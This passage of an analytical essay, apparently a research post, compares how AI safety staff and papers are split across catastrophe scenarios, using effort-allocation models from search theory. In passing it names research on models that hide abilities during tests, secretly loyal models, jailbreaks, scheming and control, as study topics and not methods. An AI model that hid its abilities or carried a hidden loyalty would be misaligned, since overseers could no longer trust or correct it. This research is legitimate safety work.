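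The staff numbers are also partly guesses. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and described the final figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess based on this information". Readers who knew the organisations corrected several entries. One put the technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at about 18 rather than 10, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people rather than 30. The non-technical figures may instead be too high. The list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from transformative AI.

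One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for earlier years kept rising as more organisations came to light, and suggested that the 2025 total might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese thought a change of method explained part of the rise. Any undercount is probably larger in some areas than others, which would distort the comparison between them, because a search for AI safety organisations will miss people who work on military AI or biosecurity under another name.

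Arb Research estimated staff by research agenda instead, which avoids the single-category problem. Its six agendas on multi-agent questions add up to between 40 and 65 FTEs, about four to six times McAleese's figure, though the sum counts some people more than once because the same names recur across agendas. That would be 6% to 10% of the technical field if the rest of McAleese's list stayed the same, but other counts would change too. Arb Research puts more than 500 people on training current models to behave better, nearly as many as McAleese counts in the whole technical field. It estimates 10 to 50 for tests of whether AI can help make biological and chemical weapons. These estimates took about two hours of work per agenda, and the review deliberately leaves out most research on misuse, policy and strategy.

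All these counts are particularly incomplete for the AI companies. McAleese counts 90 technical safety staff in total at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people working on safety at AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The difference probably depends on whether the count includes employees who stop users from abusing current products.

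The companies' publications cannot establish where their research effort goes. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to judge whether 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned safety, based on their titles. The safety share had fallen sharply at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its alignment research on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models. The measured share therefore depends heavily on what each company chooses to publish, and companies have an obvious reason to withhold safety research on misuse that would help attackers.

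80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration, some of whom work on the AI-driven risk only part time. A newer estimate, from 2026, is perhaps a dozen people full time, mostly at Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. The two estimates cover different things, so the number has not necessarily fallen. McAleese's lists roughly match the newer estimate, with eight people at Forethought and two at Formation Research. A dozen people would be about 1% of the roughly 1,100 in the field, and a few dozen would be 2% to 4%.

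### A strict mapping

The strict mapping assigns each research area only to the scenario it mainly addresses. Interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, monitoring, deception research, control, model organisms and agent foundations go to misaligned takeover, because researchers usually justify them by the need to detect or prevent unintended goals. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards and biorisk go to misuse, because they mostly aim to stop people from making a model do harm.

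Multi-agent safety is harder to match to a scenario. The closest is gradual loss of control, because some of this research concerns how institutions change when AI systems do much of the work, and Arb Research lists *Gradual Disempowerment* in its multi-agent section. Dangerous-capability evaluations serve more than one scenario. For example, a test of hacking skill is useful whether a criminal uses the AI system to hack or the system hacks on its own.

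Staff in all the categories that concern making models behave as intended count toward AI takeover, those in AI security count toward misuse, and those in lock-in risk count toward AI-enabled human takeover. The large "miscellaneous" and "evaluations" categories cover too many purposes to assign to a single scenario.

| Scenario | Papers | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 1,406 (60%) | 265 (44%) |
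| Misuse | 786 (34%) | 21 (3%) |
| Gradual loss of control | 45 (2%) | 11 (2%) |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 0 | 2 (0.3%) |
| AI-exacerbated war | 0 | 0 |
| No single scenario | 91 (4%) | 305 (50%) |

Takeover comes first in both columns and accounts for 89% of the staff with a single scenario. The columns differ on misuse, which gets a third of the papers but almost none of the staff. Part of the reason is that McAleese's miscellaneous category includes people who work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The universities and companies that write many of the security papers are also less likely to call themselves AI safety organisations.

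The 34% for misuse may be misleading too. Much of the early work on adversarial robustness studied image classifiers, and a jailbreak paper may be about getting a chatbot to insult people. Making models harder to trick could still help prevent a catastrophe, but only three papers are specifically about biorisk, the standard example of catastrophic misuse. Adding every dangerous-capability evaluation brings the number to 58, or 2.5% of the total. Misuse is either well researched or one of the most neglected scenarios, depending on which papers count.

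Takeover accounts for 60% of the papers, but its share rises to 91% without security research (robustness, red-teaming and safeguards). The field therefore looks much narrower to someone who thinks of AI safety mainly as alignment research than to someone who includes security.

### A generous mapping

The strict mapping doesn't account for methods developed for one scenario that can also work in another. Interpretability is the clearest case. A tool that finds hidden goals in a model might also find that a company executive had secretly made the model loyal to them, and 80,000 Hours lists audits of this kind among the more promising defences against power concentration. Researchers can also use interpretability to locate and remove dangerous knowledge in a model. One of the papers that Arb Research lists presents a form of interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment.

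A generous mapping divides each paper equally among all the scenarios it could plausibly help with.

| Research areas | Papers | Scenarios that share the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, alignment training | 1,114 | Misaligned takeover, gradual loss of control, misuse, human takeover |
| Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards | 783 | Misaligned takeover, misuse |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Misaligned takeover, gradual loss of control |
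| Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring | 108 | Misaligned takeover, misuse |
| Scheming and deception, control, model organisms | 48 | Misaligned takeover, human takeover |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Misaligned takeover, gradual loss of control, war |
| Policy and governance, strategy and forecasting | 34 | All five |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Misaligned takeover |
| Biorisk | 3 | Misuse |
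| AI welfare | 2 | None |

Under this rule, each interpretability paper counts as a quarter of a paper towards gradual loss of control. Scalable oversight research also counts partly towards that scenario because part 1 of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems whose work people can no longer judge. Security research counts partly towards takeover because red teams also test whether models resist being shut down, and because safeguards can block a harmful action regardless of who or what initiated it.

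Each category of technical staff is assigned to the same scenarios as the research area closest to it. The miscellaneous group is split between takeover and misuse because McAleese describes it as a mixture of oversight, robustness and jailbreak research. The final column adds the 489 non-technical FTEs that McAleese lists by organisation, divided equally among the five scenarios.

| Scenario | Papers | Technical FTEs | All FTEs |
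|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 38% | 40% | 31% |
| Misuse | 32% | 36% | 29% |
| Gradual loss of control | 16% | 11% | 15% |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| AI-exacerbated war | 1% | 1% | 10% |

AI takeover no longer gets most of the effort, and gradual loss of control and human takeover get a substantial share. But even on generous assumptions, war gets only about 1% of the technical work, because almost none of the technical areas makes a war between nuclear powers much less likely.

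Governance work raises war's share of the whole field to 10%, but only because that work is divided equally among the five scenarios. The largest organisation on the non-technical list, the European AI Office, has 50 people, and its job is to enforce a law on commercial AI. It is hard to believe that a fifth of its work reduces the chance of war. If the only non-technical staff working on war were the 20 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies technology and national security, war's share would be about 2%.

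The generous mapping is also too generous in other ways. It treats an hour of interpretability research as equally useful against four very different problems, though the researchers will usually have had only one in mind. And if gradual disempowerment can happen with well-aligned AI, better alignment training would do little to prevent it. But the strict mapping is also hard to defend, because it gives a tool no credit for being able to expose a secret loyalty.

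### The complaint that takeover is neglected

Some safety researchers think takeover also lacks direct work. Chi Nguyen's *PSA* (2026), a post first titled "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment", argues that most of the safety community does not work directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nguyen wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction did. The post takes no position on whether this is a mistake, and notes that neither of its two authors works on alignment. After readers objected, Nguyen called the original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to refer to direct work on superintelligence.

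Nguyen's short list of those who do such work includes the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. Most other safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, assess risks, develop control methods, work on policy or study how misalignment arises. Many people also align current models, hoping that those models will help align their successors. Nguyen accepts that all of this may help with superintelligence, but only indirectly.

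By McAleese's figures, the strictest count would be 12 FTEs, four at ARC and eight in the active agent-foundations groups, or 2% of the technical field. About as many people work on multi-agent alignment, although this strictest count excludes the researchers at Google DeepMind and in universities whom Nguyen also counts.

In a reply to the post, one writer estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment research, counting work on scalable oversight, interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour in models, and how models generalise from their training to new situations. The writer expected many of these techniques to remain important as AI becomes more powerful. They also agreed with part of Nguyen's complaint, and thought that machine-learning researchers and policymakers underrate methods that could work at any level of capability.

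The disagreement is mostly about whether techniques that work on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. Doubters argue that the easiest ways to align a weak model often rely on its weakness, such as its inability to fool the people checking it. Those who disagree expect developers to align systems slightly more capable than people, learn from them and move on to the next generation. One reader suggested that Nguyen should have distinguished techniques meant to work for any AI from those meant only for the earliest superintelligent systems, since aligning those early systems might be much easier. Another reader found the list inconsistent because it counts research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that people can judge hard questions, even though debate is not expected to work at every level of capability either.

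A fair comparison has to apply the same standard to every scenario, so Nguyen's definition does not show that takeover gets less attention than the others. If only direct work counts, roughly a dozen people work on the theory of aligning superintelligent AI, and perhaps a dozen work full time on power concentration. The number working directly on gradual disempowerment is probably similar, judging from the few multi-agent researchers and the five people at ACS. By that standard, effort looks fairly even across these scenarios because each gets so little. The field seems concentrated on takeover only if its several hundred empirical researchers count as working on takeover.

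### How large the gap is

A simple measure of the gap is the share of total effort that would have to move between scenarios for each scenario's share of effort to equal its probability. This match is only a baseline, and may not be the best way to divide effort.

The 2020 survey's means, scaled down to add up to 100%, give about 48% to the three AI takeover scenarios, 14% to misuse, 14% to war and 24% to other scenarios. Research on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled human takeover counts towards "other scenarios" here. Under the strict mapping, 63% of the assigned conference papers are on takeover, 35% on misuse, 2% on gradual loss of control and none on war. The share of papers is 15 points higher than the share of probability for takeover and 21 points higher for misuse, so 36% of the effort would have to move to match the survey.

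If part 1 of *What failure looks like* counts as gradual loss of control, takeover's share of the probability falls to about 30% and the gap grows to 53%. The ranges below cover both readings.

| Effort counted | Strict mapping | Generous mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 36–53% | 24–25% |
| Conference papers without security research | 49–66% | 13–17% |
| Technical FTEs | 41–58% | 26–32% |
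| Technical and non-technical FTEs | No useful figure | 15% |

There is no useful strict figure for the whole field, because most non-technical organisations work on several scenarios at once.

Including governance cuts the generous estimate for staff roughly in half, from between 26% and 32% to 15%. Including security research reduces the gap by 13 points under the strict mapping, because it offsets some of the concentration on takeover. It increases the gap under the generous mapping, because misuse's share of the effort already exceeds its share of the probability once alignment and interpretability research are counted toward it.

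The gap is therefore between 13% and 66% of the effort. The strict figures are probably too high, since some interpretability and alignment research helps with other scenarios, and the generous ones are probably too low, since this research is unlikely to help with them all equally. A gap of between a quarter and a half of the effort seems most reasonable. The largest source of uncertainty is how much credit for interpretability and alignment training should go to scenarios other than takeover. Whether jailbreak research helps prevent catastrophic misuse also makes a large difference, as does the classification of part 1.

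The estimates are also uncertain because the probabilities date from 2020, while most of the papers are from the past two years. If the risk of takeover has since doubled and the other risks have not changed, the strict estimate for conference papers, with part 1 counted as takeover, falls from 36% to 25%. If the other risks have doubled instead, the estimate rises to 48%.

War's share of the research effort is smaller than its share of the probability in every version of the calculation, but these counts cover only people who work on AI safety. Diplomats and arms-control specialists also reduce the risk of war, and biosecurity researchers reduce the risk from engineered pathogens whether or not AI helped to design them. 80,000 Hours points out that many people in governments, courts and universities work on power concentration in general. Nobody has estimated how much of this work would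 still help if AI were the cause. If enough of it would, counting it could close much of the gap for the scenarios that people bring about deliberately. It would close less of the gap for gradual disempowerment, which has no comparable older field devoted to it.

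## How effort should be divided for a given set of probabilities

Calling a difference between effort and probability a gap assumes that the two should match. A common rule in risk management supports this assumption. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000 for the advice to rank risks by expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) and allocate effort in proportion. Existential catastrophes are all extremely bad, so their expected harm depends mostly on probability. If a field of 1,000 researchers accepted the means from the 2020 survey and followed this rule, about 480 would work on the three AI takeover scenarios, 140 each on misuse and war, and 240 on other scenarios.

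The scenarios may not be equally bad. The survey described part 2 of *What failure looks like* as humans going extinct or losing all influence over the future, but part 1 as humans losing only some influence. Someone who thought part 1 was half as bad as part 2 should give it half the weight.

A bigger problem is that the rule ignores tractability, and it can fail even when research on every scenario is equally productive. Suppose each researcher removes the same fraction of a scenario's original risk, however many others already work on it. Every researcher would then achieve more than three times as much by working on takeover as by working on war, so everyone should work on takeover until no takeover risk is left. Dividing effort makes sense only because returns diminish, and the best division depends on how fast they diminish.

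### Logarithmic returns

Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of effort brings the same benefit. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then reduce a scenario's risk by as much as going from 100 to 200. Let pᵢ be the probability of scenario i, xᵢ the effort on it, and aᵢ its tractability. The risk that the work removes is pᵢaᵢ ln xᵢ, plus a constant, so one more unit of effort removes about pᵢaᵢ ÷ xᵢ. In the best division this amount is the same for every scenario, because otherwise moving a researcher from a scenario where it is low to one where it is high would reduce the total risk. If λ is the common value, then

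pᵢaᵢ ÷ xᵢ = λ, and therefore xᵢ = pᵢaᵢ ÷ λ.

Since λ is the same for every scenario, effort should be proportional to probability times tractability. If two scenarios are equally likely but one is three times as tractable, the more tractable one should get three times the effort. If all the scenarios are equally tractable, effort should be proportional to probability, as the ISO rule recommends.

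Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns from research. It treats a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with the value of their solutions. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 person-years on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, and get about the same benefit from each group. The pattern is similar if they choose problems by benefit per unit of effort, or if they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once.

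The argument is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. It fails if one discovery is worth far more than the rest, so someone who expects a single breakthrough to solve alignment should not rely on the logarithmic rule. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites supporting data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and past research progress, but these are all very different from AI safety.

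If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, the most likely scenarios should get more than a proportional share of effort. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling their total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduces the value of further effort by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. If the value of further effort on every scenario always fell at that rate, the best division would be roughly proportional to the square of the probability, and a scenario three times as likely would deserve about nine times the effort. With 200 such problems, the factor is 1.9 and the best division is nearly proportional to probability. Cotton-Barratt doubts that many real fields behave like the first example, because work in a field usually increases the number of questions people are trying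 to answer.

The formula also gives the first hour of work on an untouched scenario infinite value, which can't be right. One way to fix this is to count useful work by people outside AI safety, and make the combined effort proportional to probability times tractability. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers, war has 14% of the probability, and diplomats and arms-control specialists already do as much to prevent it as 200 safety researchers would. If the scenarios are equally tractable and outsiders work on none of the others, war should get 14% of the combined 1,200, or 168. Outsiders already do more than that, so the best number of safety researchers on war is zero.

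In this model, diminishing returns are already a reason to spread effort, and uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't add another, although a reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* suggested that the respondents' uncertainty could be a reason to diversify. The benefit of any division is a sum in which each scenario's probability appears once, as a multiplier, so someone who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30% should act as if it were 20%. For the same reason, the survey's means are more useful here than its medians. Uncertainty does make it worth investigating the scenarios further, if researchers can change direction once they learn more.

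### The tractability that the current division implies

The logarithmic rule can also be used backwards. If the current division of effort is the best one, each scenario's tractability must be proportional to its share of the effort divided by its share of the probability. Suppose that AI-exacerbated war has 17% of the probability, and that multi-agent safety, with about 2% of the papers, represents all the work on it. Then

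tractability of war ÷ average tractability elsewhere = (2 ÷ 98) ÷ (17 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.1.

Doubling the effort on war would have to remove a share of war's risk only a tenth as large as the share that doubling the effort on another scenario would, on average, remove from that scenario's risk. The average weights each of the other scenarios by its probability.

This is an illustration rather than an estimate. Its most doubtful assumption is that multi-agent papers address the war scenario. The papers that make up the 2%, counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), study how AI systems interact, which may do little to stop one nuclear power from attacking another. If none of them helps, the implied tractability of war is zero. The calculation also assumes that returns are logarithmic, that conference papers are a fair measure of effort and that nobody outside the field works on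 the problem. The 17% is uncertain too. Scaling the survey's mean probabilities to add up to 100% lowers the probability of war to about 14% and raises its implied tractability to about an eighth.

The same calculation works for every scenario, under both the strict and the generous mapping of research to scenarios. The table below uses the scaled means and sets the tractability of takeover, including part 1 of *What failure looks like*, to 1.

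| Effort counted | Takeover | Misuse | War | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, strict mapping | 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Conference papers, generous mapping | 1 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Technical and non-technical staff, generous mapping | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Misuse is the only scenario with a fairly stable result. Under these assumptions, the current division is justified only if research on misuse is two to three times as tractable as research on takeover, or if many of the security papers are not about catastrophic misuse. The figures for war and the other scenarios depend almost entirely on how the mapping assigns credit.

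These numbers show what someone would have to believe, but they are not evidence that the belief is true. Any division of effort that gives every scenario at least a little can be justified by some set of tractabilities. The 2020 survey doesn't provide the missing values. In a discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its authors explained that it did not cover respondents' views on interventions.

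### Exponential returns

A different rule comes from the US Navy's research on finding things at sea. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) traces it to studies that B. O. Koopman wrote up in 1946, on how to divide a limited amount of searching among regions that might contain an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) considered the more general problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks, and Koopman (1957) treated search as an extension of that problem.

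Koopman assumed that the searcher follows a random path and so sometimes covers the same ground twice. If each short stretch of the path sweeps 1% of a region, each stretch has a 99% chance of missing an object there. After 100 stretches the searcher has swept an area equal to the whole region, but the chance of having missed the object is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of missing the object falls exponentially with effort and never reaches zero.

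Applied to AI risk, the model treats each scenario as a region and a prevented catastrophe as a found object. Each unit of effort removes the same proportion of the risk that remains, so the residual risk of scenario i is

pᵢ exp(−aᵢxᵢ).

The comparison is imperfect because finding the submarine ends the search, whereas a world that avoids a war might still lose control of AI systems later.

One more unit of effort now removes about aᵢ times the residual risk. The best division therefore makes tractability times residual risk equal for every scenario that gets any effort. If λ is again the common value, the solution is

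xᵢ = ln(pᵢaᵢ ÷ λ) ÷ aᵢ when pᵢaᵢ is greater than λ, and xᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Unlike the logarithmic rule, this one gives some scenarios no effort. Engler describes the same threshold in the search problem, where a region whose probability is too low for its size should not be searched until the total effort is large enough.

Suppose that without any safety work one scenario has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and four others have a 10% chance each, with no overlap, for a total of 80%. All five are equally tractable, with aᵢ equal to 1. Only the ratios between the probabilities matter, so 4% and 1% would give the same division. At first, a small amount of effort on the 40% scenario removes four times as much risk as the same effort on any other. This advantage shrinks as the work succeeds and disappears when the first scenario's probability has fallen to 10%. That takes ln 4, or about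 1.39, units of effort, because 40% × exp(−1.39) is about 10%.

| Total effort | Effort on first scenario | Effort on each other scenario | Residual risk of first | Residual risk of each other | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 4.85 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 5% | 5% | 25% |

After 1.39 units of effort, all of it on one scenario, the five scenarios are equally likely. No other division of that effort would have left as low a total risk. Dividing it in proportion to the original probabilities would have left about 54%, and dividing it evenly would have left 61%. Yet a survey taken at that point would find conditional probabilities of 20% each, and it would look as though 80% of the effort should move to the other scenarios. Equal probability estimates can therefore result from correctly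 concentrating effort on one scenario.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) says that people looking for lost keys usually concentrate on the most likely place until repeated failure makes them doubt the keys are there. It adds that the mathematics supports this habit.

But the example justifies concentrating on the first scenario only up to 1.39 units. After that, new effort should be spread evenly, one-fifth to each scenario. Putting the next 1.39 units entirely into the first scenario would lower the total risk from 50% to 42.5%, while spreading them evenly would lower it to 38%. Even if effort is divided correctly at every step, the cumulative total can remain lopsided for a long time. In the last row of the table, the first scenario still accounts for 43% of all the effort so far.

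The researchers in this example would not need to know in advance how much effort would eventually be available. Koopman noticed that searchers can divide a large total optimally by dividing the first part optimally and then, if it fails to find the object, dividing the rest optimally in light of that failure. According to Engler, James Dobbie worked out sufficient conditions for this property in 1963. A small field that worked only on its most likely scenario would therefore not have to undo anything after it grew, but it would have to assign its new members to other scenarios.

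The rule for new effort changes if the risk from some scenarios is harder to reduce. Suppose the four less likely scenarios are only half as tractable as the first. The field should then work only on the first until its residual risk falls to 5%, half that of each of the others, which takes 2.08 units of effort. After that, each harder scenario should get twice as much new effort as the first, because reducing its risk by the same proportion takes twice the work. Under logarithmic returns, the harder scenarios would instead get half as much effort as equally likely easier ones. In this model, low tractability is therefore a reason to delay work on a scenario, but not always a reason to give it less effort later.

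### Whether past work could explain the flat estimates

Barker (1977), in *Information Theory and the Optimal Detection Search*, proved that when returns are exponential, the search most likely to find an object also leaves the most uncertainty about the object's location if the search fails. That search makes the remaining probabilities as even as the available effort allows. Pierce (1978), in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, also states the converse, that returns must be exponential if the best search leaves the most uncertainty for every starting distribution and every amount of effort.

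Similar probability estimates across scenarios don't prove that effort was divided well. The scenarios may have been equally likely from the start, in which case effort should always have been spread evenly. The argument from residual risk works only if takeover was much more likely than the other scenarios before the work began. What the 2020 estimates imply therefore depends on which work the respondents had already taken into account.

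Suppose first that they counted only the work done by August 2020. If the scenarios were equally tractable and stood at about the same level by then, the field had already reached the point where new effort should be spread evenly. Concentration before then would be defensible, but nearly all the measured effort came later. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds only 35 safety papers from 2019 and 2020, or 1.5% of its total, compared with 999 accepted by the conferences in 2026 alone. The argument from residual risk would then justify almost none of the concentration in the paper counts.

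Respondents may instead have also counted the work they expected in future, which fits the question better because the question assumed that safety work would continue. In that case, flat estimates would describe the risks after many more years of work on takeover, and the concentration since 2020 could be what respondents had expected and thought necessary. The overall estimates that Astral Codex Ten reports, 10% with safety work and 25% without, are consistent with this. If the expected work cut the probability of takeover from 20% to 5%, that fourfold reduction would again take 1.39 units.

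On this second reading, the flat estimates don't justify abandoning work on takeover. They are low partly because respondents expected that work to happen. If the field did only half of it, the remaining takeover risk in this example would be 10 points instead of 5. The estimates can guide only effort beyond what respondents expected, and that extra effort should be spread evenly among equally tractable scenarios. The field has grown enormously since 2020, and some of that growth may be extra, but nobody recorded how much growth respondents expected.

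A survey could settle the matter by asking for each scenario's probability with and without further work. Saeri and colleagues asked experts a similar question about less extreme harms over five years. Among the five risks closest to the scenarios, the most likely was 1.3 times as likely as the least likely if nobody added new measures, and 1.7 times as likely after pragmatic efforts. The efforts the experts imagined made the risks' probabilities less even, whereas the best division of effort among equally tractable risks would have made them more even. This is only weak evidence against the residual-risk argument, partly because the experts did not have to imagine the best division.

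The exponential model may also be wrong for research. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other uses, and extended Koopman's theory to other kinds of returns. Engler gives prospecting for minerals and oil as examples of searches that don't fit the model. Research is probably closer to prospecting, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, whereas the exponential model assumes that halving a scenario's risk a second time takes no more effort than the first time.

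Suppose that each halving of a scenario's risk takes twice as much effort as the one before, so the first takes one unit, the second two and the third four. In the example with one scenario at 40% and four at 10%, the first unit should still go to the most likely scenario, which brings it down to 20%. After that, it should get two units for every one that goes to each of the others, and it remains twice as likely as each of them however long the work continues. Putting three units into it alone would make all five scenarios equally likely, at 10% each and 50% in total, but the best division of the same three units would reduce the total to 45%. With returns like these, equal estimates after concentrated work would mean that researchers had focused on the first scenario for too long.

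The answer also depends on how the scenarios are grouped. Under the logarithmic rule, splitting misuse into biological attacks and cyberattacks would not change the total effort misuse should get. Under exponential returns it could, because two scenarios that need separate research take twice the work to reduce by the same proportion. The 2020 estimates are nearly equal only if the three AI takeover scenarios are counted separately. If the same research reduces all three, they count as one scenario with 48% of the probability, compared with 14% each for misuse and war. "Other scenarios" has 24%, but it is a mixture that no single line of research would address.

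On that view the estimates were never flat, and even new effort should go only to takeover until its risk falls to the level of misuse and war, which takes about 1.2 units of effort. If part 1 of *What failure looks like* needs separate research, takeover's lead is smaller, and part 1 should start to receive effort after about 0.6 units. Nobody has measured how many papers or years of work make up a unit, so we can't use the model to tell whether the field has already passed either point.

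## Explanation by tractability: some scenarios offer less to work on

Researchers may concentrate on misaligned takeover because they can do more about it. The AI systems that might seize power will probably descend from today's models, which researchers can train, question and examine internally. They can test an idea on these models and improve it within weeks. Gradual disempowerment and war depend on governments, armies and markets, which nobody can rerun with one factor changed to see its effect.

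The contrast is easier to see in what a researcher might actually do about each scenario.

| Scenario | A research task | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Train a model to hide an ability during tests, then try to detect it | The method catches more such models without more false alarms |
| Misuse | Have a red team try to get weapons instructions out of a protected model | The team needs more time or skill to succeed |
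| AI-enabled human takeover | Secretly train a model to favour one executive, then ask auditors to examine it | The auditors find the loyalty |
| Gradual loss of control | Build an index of how far people, rather than AI systems, shape government decisions | The index gives a warning early enough for people to act |
| AI-exacerbated war | Study how leaders would react if AI could track their submarines | Rival states change their plans so that striking first is less tempting |

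The experiments on models take weeks or months, and another team can repeat them. It might take decades to learn whether the index works. If governments acted on one of its warnings, nobody could be sure afterwards that the warning had been right, and if no war followed, that would be poor evidence for any particular theory of what had prevented one.

Tractability doesn't explain well why so little research effort goes to AI-enabled human takeover. The audit in the table is almost the same experiment as the one for misaligned takeover, with an executive's goal in place of the model's own. Slow feedback might explain why few people study the politics of such a takeover, but not why so few run the audits.

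### Why Google DeepMind leaves structural risks out

Quick feedback matters more if there is little time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer measures that developers can quickly add to their current training methods. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time.

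They also assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly without a similar jump in computing power or research. If they are right, experiments on current models can reveal mistakes in the plan before models become much more capable. If they are wrong, takeover research loses much of its advantage, because results from today's models might reveal little about those more capable ones.

Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of measure that would prevent them. Besides misuse and misalignment, their categories include mistakes, which are harms the system did not know it would cause, and structural risks. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. Gradual disempowerment is a clear example, and many routes to an AI-exacerbated war probably are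 too.

Their plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe accidents much less likely than deliberate harm. They leave out structural risks because each often needs its own approach and the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. They expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks anyway.

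Needing a separate approach to each risk does make progress harder. A method for finding hidden goals may work on many models, whereas a good tax policy does nothing to stop a nuclear war. But the point about institutions mostly concerns who can act. DeepMind can change its models but cannot write an arms treaty, so its choice makes sense for DeepMind. Governments and universities have different options, as do the roughly 500 people in the field who work on policy and other non-technical questions.

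### Remedies for the less-studied scenarios

People who worry about the other scenarios concede much of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their suggestions, as 80,000 Hours summarises them, include measuring the influence of people and AI systems over the economy, culture and politics, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenues progressively and strengthening democratic processes. They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests while remaining competitive with other AI systems. The most ambitious suggestion is research on "ecosystem alignment", which would try to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values, instead of aligning one system at a time.

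Some of these remedies run into the problem they are meant to solve. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that don't, so an oversight rule would have to bind those competitors too, including foreign ones. A tax on AI revenue could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the state less dependent on their work. Measurement avoids these conflicts, but it only shows people what is happening.

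80,000 Hours says in its profile of gradual disempowerment that it is very uncertain how likely the different versions of this scenario are, and that it is unclear which interventions would be best. It mainly recommends research to understand the problem, and one reason it gives for not prioritising the problem is that there may be no good solution. It still thinks some people should probably focus on the issue.

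The proposals against extreme power concentration are more concrete. 80,000 Hours suggests that developers train AI systems to follow the law, audit them for secret loyalties and tighten security so that nobody can tamper with their training. Red teams could check the documents that specify how a model should behave for gaps that would let it help with a power grab. Governments could protect whistleblowers, write contracts with AI companies that keep any one party from gaining too much influence, and give legislatures and auditors access to the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours considers the audits and security measures quite tractable but is unsure how much of the problem the whole list would solve.

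Work on power concentration could also do harm. A detailed account of how a small group could seize power would help such a group. Publicity might persuade powerful people that their rivals are planning a takeover and that they should move first. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company but make one by officials easier. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers less adversarial language and work that is hard for power-seekers to exploit, such as audits and transparency rules. The risk of backfiring is a good reason to be careful about publishing detailed scenarios, but it hardly justifies doing few audits.

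The war scenario also offers some technical work. Engineers could design chips that keep a secure record of the computations they run. Two rival states could then each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI without seeing its models. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether someone could forge the record, but not whether the states would sign the agreement.

Michael Dickens is more pessimistic about conventional research in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). His "post-alignment problems" are those that would remain even if people solved AI alignment, including misuse and gradual disempowerment. Research agendas on these problems usually assume that exploring a list of questions will solve them, and Dickens argues that it won't. If Dickens is right, having few papers on these scenarios would not be a mistake, but there might still be far too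 little campaigning, lawmaking or diplomacy.

### What specialists consider tractable

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared 105 technical research areas by asking researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Of the 515 researchers invited, only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025.

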